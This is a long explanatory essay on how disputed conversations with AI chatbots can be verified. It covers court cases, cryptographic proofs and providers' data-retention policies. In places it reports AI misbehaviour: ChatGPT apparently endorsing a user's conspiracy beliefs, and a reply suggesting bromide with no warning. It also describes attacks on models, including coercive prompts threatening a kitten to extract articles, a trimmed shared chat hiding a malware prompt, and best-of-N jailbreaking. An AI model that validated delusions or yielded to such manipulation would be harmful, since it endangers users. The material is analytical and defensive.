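# Conversation Logging, Verifiable AI Incident Claims and User Privacy

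## What does it take to verify a disputed AI conversation?

Verifying an AI conversation means establishing, for someone who was not there, what a person and a chatbot wrote to each other. This is needed when someone makes an incident claim, a statement that an AI system said or did something harmful on a particular occasion. The claimant may be a patient, a bereaved parent or a journalist. Prosecutors have a similar interest in what the person wrote. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) recounts that when US authorities charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting the Pacific Palisades fire in Los Angeles, officials cited questions he had asked ChatGPT.

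The company that operates an AI service, the provider, controls the servers on which conversations run and usually holds the fullest record of them, the log. In *VCT*, a proposal for tamper-evident chat records, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that parties to recent cases have had to rely on seized devices, on admissions, or on the assumption that nobody altered the provider's log. An outsider with none of these has little basis for verifying a conversation.

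*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. His bromide level reached 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, which leaves no doubt that he was poisoned. But the doctors who reported the case had no log of the conversation. They could only infer from the dates that the model was version 3.5 or 4.0, and wrote that they would never know for certain what answer he received. When they put a similar question to version 3.5, the reply mentioned bromide and gave no specific health warning. That makes the man's account more believable, but it doesn't establish the wording of the answer he received, because chatbots can answer the same question differently and each answer depends on the messages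 before it. When Live Science asked for comment for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI pointed to its terms, which rule out medical use. The terms are relevant to who is to blame, but they don't help establish what the chatbot wrote.

### An invented case, and the seven claims inside it

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine on 3 March. She deletes the chat on 10 March, and the provider erases it from its systems by 9 April. On 20 June, 72 days after the erasure, she complains that the chatbot's advice put her in hospital. She has a screenshot, but the provider has no record of the chat.

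Nobody in this story necessarily behaved badly. People delete chats about their health for ordinary reasons, and a provider that really erases them does what most users would want. But her complaint contains at least seven claims, and evidence for one can leave the next unproven.

| Part of the claim | The question in the medicine case | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange took place | Did she use this chatbot on 3 March at all? | The provider's metadata (time, account, message length), traces on her device |
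| Exact words | Did the answer give the dose in the screenshot? | The log, or a copy that the provider signed at the time |
| Completeness | Did she mention another illness? Did a warning follow? | The whole record, including edits and discarded answers |
| Time | Did the answer come before she took the dose? | Server times, or a timestamp from an independent party |
| Account and person | Was it her account, and was she the one typing? | Login records for the account, other evidence for the person |
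| Model and hidden context | Which version answered, and under what instructions? | The provider's configuration records |
| Causation | Did she follow the advice, and did the dose make her ill? | Medical and pharmacy records, testimony |

A perfect transcript would settle the second row and help with several others, but it would do almost nothing for the last. In the bromide case, the doctors had laboratory results but no record of the conversation. A user with a flawless log but no medical records could show what the AI said, but not the medical harm.

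A chatbot's answer depends partly on a system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider or developer that the user normally does not see. It can also depend on the user's own instructions, which later readers may not see. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* explains that a user can write standing instructions that apply to all her chats, and that these are not shown to people who open a shared link to one of those chats. Somebody who wanted to embarrass the company could use them to tell the chatbot to leave out all warnings, then ask it an innocent question and publish its real answer.

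### Who might falsify or withhold the record

The user can falsify a conversation most easily, by inventing an answer, cropping out a warning, or omitting messages in which she steered the chatbot towards its answer. Xing and colleagues call this framing the server. They also design against a dishonest provider, which might change a stored answer, drop a message from an exported copy, or show different histories on the user's phone and laptop, though they do not document a provider doing so. Forgery inside a large company would probably require several employees to keep quiet, so in most disputes the more likely problem is that the log no longer exists or the company does not want to produce it.

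Third parties can also complicate verification. A relative or thief who has the password can chat from someone else's account. A business that runs a chatbot on its website may keep its own log and have reasons to edit it. Strangers can circulate screenshots of conversations that never happened.

### How the usual forms of proof fail

Google faced this last problem on a large scale in May 2024, just after it had put AI-written summaries at the top of search results for everyone in the US. The company admitted that some of the absurd answers people shared were real. But Google's post *AI Overviews* also reported "a very large number of faked screenshots", including dangerous answers about smoking in pregnancy, depression and leaving dogs in cars, which the company said had never appeared. Outsiders had to rely on Google's word for this. Google suggested that doubters run the search themselves,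 but the same post listed more than a dozen changes to the system, so a genuine bad answer from the week before might no longer appear.

Faking a screenshot takes little skill. MakeUseOf's *Why You Shouldn't Trust AI Chatbot Conversation Screenshots* says it takes five minutes and basic Photoshop, and shows a real and a doctored ChatGPT exchange side by side. Anyone can also change the text of a web page in the browser's developer tools and screenshot the result, which leaves no retouched pixels for an image expert to find. Even a genuine screenshot shows only the part of the conversation that fitted on the screen.

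A shared link looks like better evidence because the page sits on the provider's own site, but the address proves little about how the content was produced. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes a campaign in which criminals prompted ChatGPT to write a browser installation guide containing a command that fetched malware. They then removed the earlier dialogue and shared the rest as a chatgpt.com link. ChatGPT had written the guide, but readers could not see what the criminals had asked for. Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware* (2026) reports that by June 2026 an attacker had also used ChatGPT's code-rendering feature to build a fake outage notice on the same trusted domain.

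The ordinary rules for shared links make verification harder even when no criminals are involved. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account can cover a single response, omits the owner's name by default, and shows a snapshot that the owner can later update. Deleting the conversation removes the link, so in the medicine case any link the user had made would have stopped working when the chat was deleted on 10 March. Services also differ in how much a shared page reveals. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from public links on five services. They could extract a time for each message from ChatGPT and Grok pages, and a model version from ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini pages, but neither from Claude or Perplexity pages.

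An exported file is more complete. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says the user receives a ZIP file containing her conversations as JSON, a plain-text data format, and a viewer for reading them. Plain text is easy to edit, and the instructions mention no signature or hash that a third party could use to check the file. An export can also take up to seven days to arrive and cannot recover a deleted chat, so the user in the medicine case would have had to request one within the week, before she had any reason to. Users in business and healthcare workspaces cannot request an export themselves.

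The provider's log is the best single record where it exists, because the server wrote it at the time and can attach the model version and the account. But in a claim against the provider, the defendant holds this evidence, and an outsider cannot tell an edited log from an untouched one by looking at it. Data on the user's own computer can sometimes provide a partial cross-check. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) explores ways to recover cached data, chat logs and network traffic from that program with standard forensic tools. Such traces are harder to fake than a picture of the conversation, but they are also held by an interested party.

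### Which conversation?

All of this assumes a single conversation, but a conversation often has several branches. Suppose the user asks for the adult dose and gets answer A. She edits her question to mention a kidney complaint and gets answer B. She dislikes B, regenerates it, and gets answer C. All three answers are genuine, but the screen shows only one branch at a time. A screenshot of A would be authentic but badly misleading if she acted on C.

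An unsigned guide on the website Artificial Ideas, which is thin evidence, reports that Claude and ChatGPT keep both versions of an edited question while Gemini discards the original. Since September 2025, ChatGPT users have also been able to fork a chat at any message and continue in a separate thread (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT just quietly rolled out a game-changing upgrade*). The display can also change independently of what the server stores. In the forum thread *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)*, users complain that they can no longer reach earlier versions of their messages, and one suspects that OpenAI's servers still hold them.

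So a request for "the full conversation" needs to specify whether it means the path to one answer or everything the user read. To judge whether the chatbot answered C badly, an investigator needs the path that led to C, because that was the model's context. Judging whether the advice caused the harm requires everything the user read, including A and B. If the user has deleted a branch, a record of the remaining ones can be word-for-word accurate but still incomplete.

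### Hashes, commitments, signatures and timestamps

Cryptographers have standard tools for some of these problems. The basic one is the hash, a short fixed-length value that a computer calculates from data of any length. With SHA-256, a common method, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a 64-character value that begins d7a8fbb3. Changing "dog" to "cog" gives a value that begins e4c4d8f3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who kept the hash of a conversation in March can check in June whether a transcript has exactly the same text.

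A hash can only reveal changes to the data it was calculated from. Xing and colleagues calculate one hash per exchange from the question, the answer, the model settings, details of any uploaded files, the time, and the previous exchange's hash. Because each hash depends on the one before it, changing an early message changes every later hash on that branch.

A bare hash does not hide a short text well. There are only so many ways to ask about the dose of a common painkiller, and a curious person could hash thousands of likely questions and look for a match. A salted commitment closes that gap. The computer picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the message *m*, and publishes only the hash of the two together:

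*C* = Hash(*r* ‖ *m*)

Guessing *m* without *r* is infeasible. To prove the message later, its owner reveals both *r* and *m*, and anyone can recalculate *C*. The owner cannot swap in a different message, because that would require finding another pair that gives the same hash.

A digital signature shows where a text came from, which neither tool does. The signer uses a private key to calculate a value from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this signer approved exactly this text, provided the public key really belongs to the company it is supposed to. If the provider signed each answer and gave the user the signed receipt, she could prove to a stranger that the provider had signed those words, without the provider's help. A signature on the words still does not cover much of the table. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the traffic between AI services and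 their customers, lists what its signatures cannot prove, including that a response is true and that it came from a specific internal version of the model.

A trusted timestamp is a signed statement by an independent party that a given hash existed at a given time. That party doesn't need to see the text. If the user had obtained a timestamp for her screenshot on 3 March, she could show that she had not made the picture up after her hospital stay, but not that the chatbot wrote the words in it, because a timestamping service would also stamp the hash of a forgery.

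These tools have to be in place before the dispute. If the user hashes, signs and timestamps her screenshot on 20 June, she proves only that it existed on that date.

### Everyone else's questions

The simplest remedy would be for providers to keep every chat. A provider cannot know on 3 March which chat will matter on 20 June, so it would have to keep all of them for 109 days to still have this one. Columbia University's *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'* cites an OpenAI report that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions. At that rate, the provider would have to store about 4.4 billion person-days of health questions to preserve her one chat.

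Stored conversations are also used in ways their writers did not foresee. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million of them to lawyers for the New York Times in a copyright case, Malkin reports. Shared links carry a similar risk on a smaller scale. For a time in 2025 users could let search engines list their shared chats, an option that OpenAI then withdrew, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*. Yan and colleagues built their collection of conversations by searching the Internet Archive for the addresses of shared links, and used software to remove names and phone numbers before publishing it.

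Stronger proof reduces users' privacy even if the provider stores nothing extra. At present, a person whose private chat leaks can say the screenshot is fake, and nobody can prove otherwise. Secure messaging engineers call this deniability, and some design for it. A user who keeps a copy signed by the provider loses this deniability, because anyone who steals the copy can prove it is real.

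## What have real disputes over AI conversations turned on?

In August 2026 the Washington Post reviewed public court cases from the previous two years and found 12 that cite chatbot conversations. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), which summarises the review, adds that the true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence that lawyers and police collect never becomes public. The count is weak evidence of how often anyone disputes what a chat contains.

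Many of these conversations are evidence about the user, in cases where nobody is complaining about the AI. A teenager identified in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their platforms had contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. The defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a chat from October 2024 in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. R.K.C. later settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. A lawyer at the firm representing him told the Post that the messages made no difference to the outcome. In TechSpot's account, nobody doubts that he wrote them. Any dispute would have been over what a teenager's confused question revealed about his motives.

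According to a police affidavit, the Florida case against Darren Zhou began when OpenAI contacted the FBI after he repeatedly described to ChatGPT plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police identified the woman and found that he had sent her anonymous messages. The chats made the threats more credible, police said, but the messages she had received were separate evidence. Zhou pleaded guilty in August 2026 to stalking and making electronic threats, so the chat record was never tested at trial.

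The prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht over the Pacific Palisades fire shows that the meaning of a chat can be disputed even when its wording is known. The affidavit that investigators filed in October 2025 describes an image of a burning city that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier. It also quotes his question, from the night of the first fire, about whether a person is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes. Investigators read the question as an attempt to create an innocent explanation, but it could equally have come from a frightened man who had dropped a cigarette. Rinderknecht pleaded not guilty. A signed and timestamped copy of the chat would establish the time of the question but not his reason for asking it, which the prosecution also needs to show.

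### Families who found the chats

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family had a copy of the conversations before suing. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation, found months of conversations with ChatGPT, and quoted them at length in the complaint they filed that August. OpenAI told NBC News that the excerpts were accurate but lacked the full context of ChatGPT's answers. In its formal response in November 2025, the company said the full history showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times, and it denied causing his death.

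So the provider conceded the wording almost at once, and the argument moved to completeness and causation. The 100 referrals to a helpline are relevant, but they can't rebut the family's case alone, because the same transcript could also contain a few very harmful replies, and the order and timing would then matter. OpenAI filed the fuller transcripts under seal, which protects the family's privacy but also prevents outsiders from checking either side's reading.

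Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, which runs the role-play service Character.AI, came closer to a dispute over who wrote the words. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, and her complaint that October reproduced romantic and sexual messages from the service's characters. The company told CBS News that Sewell had rewritten some of the characters' replies to make them explicit, which the service allowed users to do. If so, even a genuine screenshot of those replies would attribute his words to the model. Settling the point would require the edit history, which is on the company's servers. Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company was withholding her son's final messages as trade secrets. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided who wrote which lines.

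The estate of Suzanne Adams had much less of the chat record. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had posted videos of himself scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT, in which it appeared to endorse his belief that people were conspiring against him. The estate relied on those videos when it sued OpenAI that December. They show no conversation about killing his mother, and the complaint says that OpenAI declined to provide the full history. Any conversations from the days before the deaths would be the most important evidence of causation, and only OpenAI could say whether they still existed. The alleged refusal is awkward for OpenAI, which in the Raine case had asked for the whole conversation to be considered. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the cases differently, since the chats were Soelberg's rather than his mother's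 and privacy law limits what a provider may hand over, but the company still had a say in when the full context came out.

After the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the dispute was about what OpenAI had known. The company confirmed that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025, and that staff had considered telling the police but decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat. The family of a wounded girl sued OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI's staff had already reviewed the account, so nobody needed to prove to the company what the attacker had written. The family needed the text, and a record of who at OpenAI saw it and when, to judge whether the company's decision was reasonable.

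### *New York Times v. OpenAI*: the prompts

The best documented dispute over chat records is a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models and that ChatGPT reproduced some of them for users. The Times attached examples to its complaint as Exhibit J. Other publishers brought similar suits, and the federal court in Manhattan now handles the cases together.

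OpenAI replied in a June 2025 filing that the newspapers had engineered the evidence, and accused them of paying experts to manipulate its services into producing snippets of their work (OpenAI, 2025). It pointed to an exhibit from another plaintiff, the Center for Investigative Reporting, in which the prompts threatened to murder a kitten and start a thermonuclear war unless the model completed articles word for word. It also quoted the newspapers conceding at a September 2024 hearing that the Times's exhibit did not show how the average user behaves.

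OpenAI says the model did produce the text, but under prompting that no ordinary reader would try. The dispute is therefore about the context of the outputs, and the Times, as the claimant, held the missing part of it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026, more than two years after the complaint, OpenAI was still asking the court to make the Times hand over the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J.

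OpenAI could also check the Exhibit J examples against the logs of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The newspapers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), say it searched those logs for the examples shortly after the complaint. They also allege that it destroyed virtually all of its API logs. An outsider trying to check the exhibit today would probably depend on whatever the Times kept.

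Both sides also tested the models with new prompts. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI says it prompted its models about 710 randomly chosen works and got no verbatim copying in more than 68,000 answers. The newspapers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models that the public cannot use, and by OpenAI's account extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works. Such tests measure what a model can be made to write. This is useful in a copyright case, but it doesn't establish what a particular user received, and the doctors' test in the bromide case had the same limitation.

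### The order to keep deleted chats

The newspapers needed OpenAI's logs to learn what real users had received. They asked OpenAI in January 2024 to preserve the logs, and a year later asked the court to order it to do so. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". Wang's *Order* (2025) recounts that she also asked whether OpenAI could separate out or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. On 13 May 2025 she ordered the company to preserve and segregate, from then on, all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

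The newspapers argued that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are more likely to delete the chat afterwards. OpenAI objected that the newspapers had no evidence for this, that it already held tens of billions of undeleted conversations which they could sample, and that the order overrode the choices of hundreds of millions of users. The first two points are good ones, but nobody can test whether deleted chats are different without keeping some of them. A small random sample would have been enough for that test.

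According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or API customers with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and answers. For those covered, OpenAI kept chats that it would normally have erased within 30 days of deletion, and stored them separately, where only a small legal and security team could access them.

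If the events in the medicine case had taken place in 2025, the order would have come too late to save the user's chat, because OpenAI would have erased it by 9 April, over a month earlier. If she had deleted it in late April instead, it would still have been waiting for erasure on 13 May, and the order would have preserved it. Even then, OpenAI said it could use the chats it stored under the order only to meet legal obligations, so she would probably have needed a court's help to see her own conversation.

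OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025. In News Plaintiffs and OpenAI's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the two sides agreed that OpenAI would keep the data it had already preserved, with some exceptions. OpenAI said in October that this was limited data from April to September 2025, that none of it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and that it was not handing any of it over at that time.

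### Twenty million conversations

The logs the newspapers eventually received came from a different period. They had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI negotiated that down to 20 million, citing cost. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs. So the sample did not include the conversations that Wang's order had saved from deletion, a step that had seriously reduced users' privacy.

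OpenAI then declined to hand over the full sample, and Wang ordered it to do so on 7 November 2025. On 2 December she rejected its request to reconsider, saying that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk given the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). In its December objection, OpenAI (2025) also contested an order to give the same conversations to the plaintiffs in a related class action. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld Wang's production order in January 2026.

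The first version arrived on 15 December with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data unusable, and OpenAI produced a more readable version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The newspapers complain that even the second version hid some of their own names and web domains. De-identification is therefore a risky remedy, because removing enough to reassure users can also remove the information an investigator needs.

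The sample had also changed after it was first selected. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had kept deleting logs while the preservation order was in force, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at over two million, or 10 percent of the sample, though the two figures they itemise seem to add up to about 1.7 million. Their expert argues that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched news pages from the web.

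The substitutions probably made little difference to the findings on verbatim copying. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 cases in the 20 million logs and that, by OpenAI's account, the newspapers' experts found rates in the same range. If the replaced conversations had contained copying at ten times that rate, the swap would have hidden about 21 cases, and the true count would be around 45, or about two in every million. The substitutions could matter more for the newspapers' other complaint, that ChatGPT built its answers on articles it had just fetched, because a search for copied passages misses most of that. The calculation also leaves out deleted and temporary chats, which were never in the sample.

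### Eighty-eight million more, and the sanctions motion

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that she postponed deciding a request for sanctions (penalties for misconduct in handling evidence).

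The newspapers filed a fuller sanctions motion on 9 July. Their main allegation is that OpenAI spent two years telling the court it could not readily search its logs for their articles, even though it had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023 and had tools to search them. They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of consumer conversations after the Times sued, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News accusing the company of "hiding and destroying evidence".

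The newspapers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to treat it as established that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. They also want the jury to be told this and their legal costs to be paid. Treating the copying as established would be the most drastic step, because it would replace a measured rate of about one in a million with a finding against OpenAI, on the ground that OpenAI made the measurement unreliable.

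The motion needs careful reading because it is one side's argument and much of the testimony behind it is redacted. For example, the newspapers say OpenAI's witness admitted that the company had considered complying with the May 2025 order and decided not to, but the answer they are paraphrasing is redacted in the public copy. Wang did say at a hearing in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI answered the motion in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes the company as calling the motion an "end run around proving their case", and Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the newspapers are complaining about routine practices in a heavily litigated case.

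Public accounts of the case so far show no ruling on the motion. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) reports that, after receiving the motion, Wang told the parties to propose a timetable for written arguments. The motion was still pending on 4 September, when the newspapers requested judgment against OpenAI but held back their claims about ChatGPT's answers until the court resolved the motion. In mid-October, the same blog's case tracker, *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, listed no sanctions decision among its recent posts. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported on 2 November that the wider question of fair use was also undecided.

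Most of this trouble came from searching by content. The newspapers did not know which users had received their articles, so they needed to look through everybody's chats. A patient who disputes one answer knows her account and the date, so if the provider still has her conversation, it can find it without reading anyone else's.

### How often was authenticity the issue?

Of these eight disputes, only Garcia's included an argument that words attributed to the chatbot were someone else's. The company blamed an editing feature and did not accuse the family of forgery. OpenAI's complaint about the Times's prompts is similar, but OpenAI accepts that the model wrote the text. Access or completeness was in dispute in four cases: those of the Times, the Raines, Garcia and the Adams estate. Causation was central to the three suits over deaths that families linked to chatbots, and it is also an issue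 in the Tumbler Ridge suit.

Eight prominent cases are too few and unrepresentative to show that forged chats are rare, and lawyers tend to take cases with a good record. The woman in the medicine case, who has one screenshot and no log behind it, might never find a lawyer, and then her dispute would not appear in the Post's count or anywhere else. Authenticity was also easy to settle in some of these cases because the provider still had the conversation. OpenAI could confirm the Raines' excerpts soon after they were published. If it had erased that history, the family would have had to prove that the copies from the phone were genuine, and the company could not have pointed to the 100 referrals.

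## What do AI companies keep, and for how long?

A provider can only confirm a conversation it still has. For most people who use ChatGPT or Claude, that depends mainly on whether they deleted it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, saved and archived chats stay in the account until the user deletes them or a workspace policy removes them. A deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately, and OpenAI normally removes it from its systems within 30 days. The user cannot recover it during that time, even through OpenAI's support staff. If the woman in the medicine case had wanted her deleted chat back on 11 March, the provider would probably still have had it, but she could not have recovered it.

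Anthropic, which makes Claude, states the same 30-day period for deleted chats in personal accounts (*How long do you store my data?*) and in business accounts and the API (*How long do you store my organization’s data?*). The two companies differ more in what they keep for safety and training.

| Data, as of early December 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them or a workspace policy removes them | Until the user deletes them |
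| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days, longer for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 days, longer for legal reasons, disputes or rule-breaking |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in business accounts, unless flagged |
| API traffic | Up to 30 days by default; some features store more | Up to 30 days by default; some features store more |
| Flagged content | Longer than 30 days where security or law requires | Up to 2 years |
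| Safety scores | Up to 30 days by default in API logs | Up to 7 years for flagged chats |
| Training data | De-identified chats are exempt from the 30-day deletion | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |

A safety score is the output of software that checks chats against the company's rules. Anthropic keeps the score of a flagged chat for up to five years longer than the chat itself. Once the chat is deleted, no one can check the score against the text, so an investigator who found a high score couldn't tell whether the user had been planning a crime or writing a thriller.

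Flagging also does little to help someone like the woman in the medicine case. Anthropic flags chats that appear to violate its usage policy, which mostly catches users who misuse the model. She says she asked an ordinary question and got a dangerous answer. An ordinary question wouldn't trigger a flag, so Anthropic would probably keep the chat for the standard 30 days.

Anthropic keeps the data associated with a user's feedback for five years, far longer than a deleted chat, so pressing the thumbs-down button might have preserved her conversation. But she would have pressed it only if she had recognised the answer as bad when she read it, and then she presumably wouldn't have taken the dose.

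OpenAI promises to erase a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has already removed the identifying details and separated the chat from the account. The exact words might then survive, but the company may have no way of telling whose they were. The surviving copy poses some privacy risk to the user and would hardly help her prove an incident claim. Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training, but cannot remove them from training runs in progress or models it has already trained.

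Files have separate retention rules. A file that a ChatGPT user has saved to her library remains there after she deletes the chat where she used it. If the woman had uploaded and saved a photo of the medicine box, the photo could have outlasted the conversation. It would support her claim that she had the medicine, but not her account of what the chatbot told her.

OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that a temporary chat isn't saved in the user's history or used for training, but that OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. This is the worst of the ordinary settings for a dispute, because the user can't return to the chat after leaving it, while OpenAI may still have a copy. If a custom GPT sends data from the chat to another company, that company may keep the data for longer under its own policy.

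In 2025 Google's Gemini app deleted activity after 18 months by default and kept temporary chats for 72 hours. It kept chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them, but separated them from the user's account. Microsoft's consumer Copilot also stored conversations for 18 months by default, and xAI promised to remove deleted Grok chats within 30 days. An 18-month limit is much more useful than a 30-day one to someone who makes a claim late, but it also removes chats that users never deleted and may have assumed were permanent.

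### Zero data retention

Businesses usually reach the same models through an API, where the default retention period is also about a month. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, answers and the output of its safety classifiers. Some features store conversations separately. Unless a developer turns storage off, the Responses interface keeps each response for at least 30 days, and the Conversations interface keeps its contents until the developer deletes them.

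OpenAI offers approved customers zero data retention (ZDR), which keeps their prompts and answers out of its abuse logs. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retain this content after processing a request and says its staff cannot review it.

OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) option has several exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, because US law requires it to report such material. Some features need storage to work, so OpenAI still keeps a copy of the data when a ZDR customer uses Conversations. To save computation, OpenAI may also keep encrypted intermediate data from a prompt for up to 24 hours. If the model sends data to an outside tool, the tool's operator applies its own retention policy.

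ZDR applies to content, and OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing information as a separate category. OpenAI might therefore still be able to show that a customer's software made a request at a certain time. But the customer is typically a business with many users, and a billing record for its account wouldn't necessarily identify the person who was typing.

ZDR also does not restrict the business's own records. Suppose a pharmacy runs a medicine chatbot on OpenAI's models under ZDR. OpenAI might keep nothing while the pharmacy keeps every conversation for ten years, or neither might keep anything. A patient who reads only that the AI company has "zero retention" cannot tell whether the pharmacy keeps their conversations.

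### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR by default on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on 9 November. Anthropic requires prompts and answers on these models to be kept for at least 30 days, even when a customer reaches them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule changed retention only for organisations that had ZDR, because the company already kept everyone else's chats.

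Anthropic's main reason for keeping data is that software checking requests one at a time, without keeping a record of them, will miss some attacks. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Each attempt might look odd but harmless, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares the attempts. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as larger examples.

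Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Anthropic's August risk report as predicting that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic accepted that commercial cost, so it probably believes its own security argument. But the argument only shows that someone has to store the conversations for a while, not that Anthropic has to do it.

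Anthropic also bars all its staff from reading the stored text by default. If the safety software flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and the system records each access in a log that they cannot change or suppress. The family in the Tumbler Ridge case needs this kind of record from OpenAI. But an access log does not show that the conversation itself is unaltered, and an outsider would have to take Anthropic's word that the log is tamper-proof.

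### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI said on 19 August that it would continue to offer zero data retention (ZDR), and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI accepted the premise of Anthropic's argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access and which security tools would detect it in another. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might reveal a planned attack.

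OpenAI objected to where Anthropic kept the text. Many customers hold health records, financial data or other people's secrets, and letting an AI company store these can conflict with their security duties or their promises to clients. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. OpenAI probably did have that commercial motive too, but it doesn't make the design any worse.

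The rollout began on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by a consulting firm that sells advice on such matters. Convective describes the process from OpenAI's implementation guide:

1. A safety classifier picks out an exchange, or the system selects it as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner.
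3. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the record, but no copy of the text.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find one, OpenAI sees the category and severity of the alert.

The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it with its own records. If OpenAI takes action against the account, the customer can share the text to appeal. Under "zero data retention", OpenAI has no copy, but the customer may now have up to 30 days of encrypted conversations that it would not otherwise have stored.

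OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its API documentation now refers readers to an appendix of that paper. The documentation also allows two kinds of retention that considerably weaken the August promise. OpenAI can tell a customer in writing that a model is no longer available to it with zero data retention. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI then stores that customer's content in encrypted form on its own infrastructure, and staff do not read it unless the law requires them to. Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, the company may keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. Customers get advance notice in both cases, but these clauses matter to any business that chose OpenAI because it would never hold the text.

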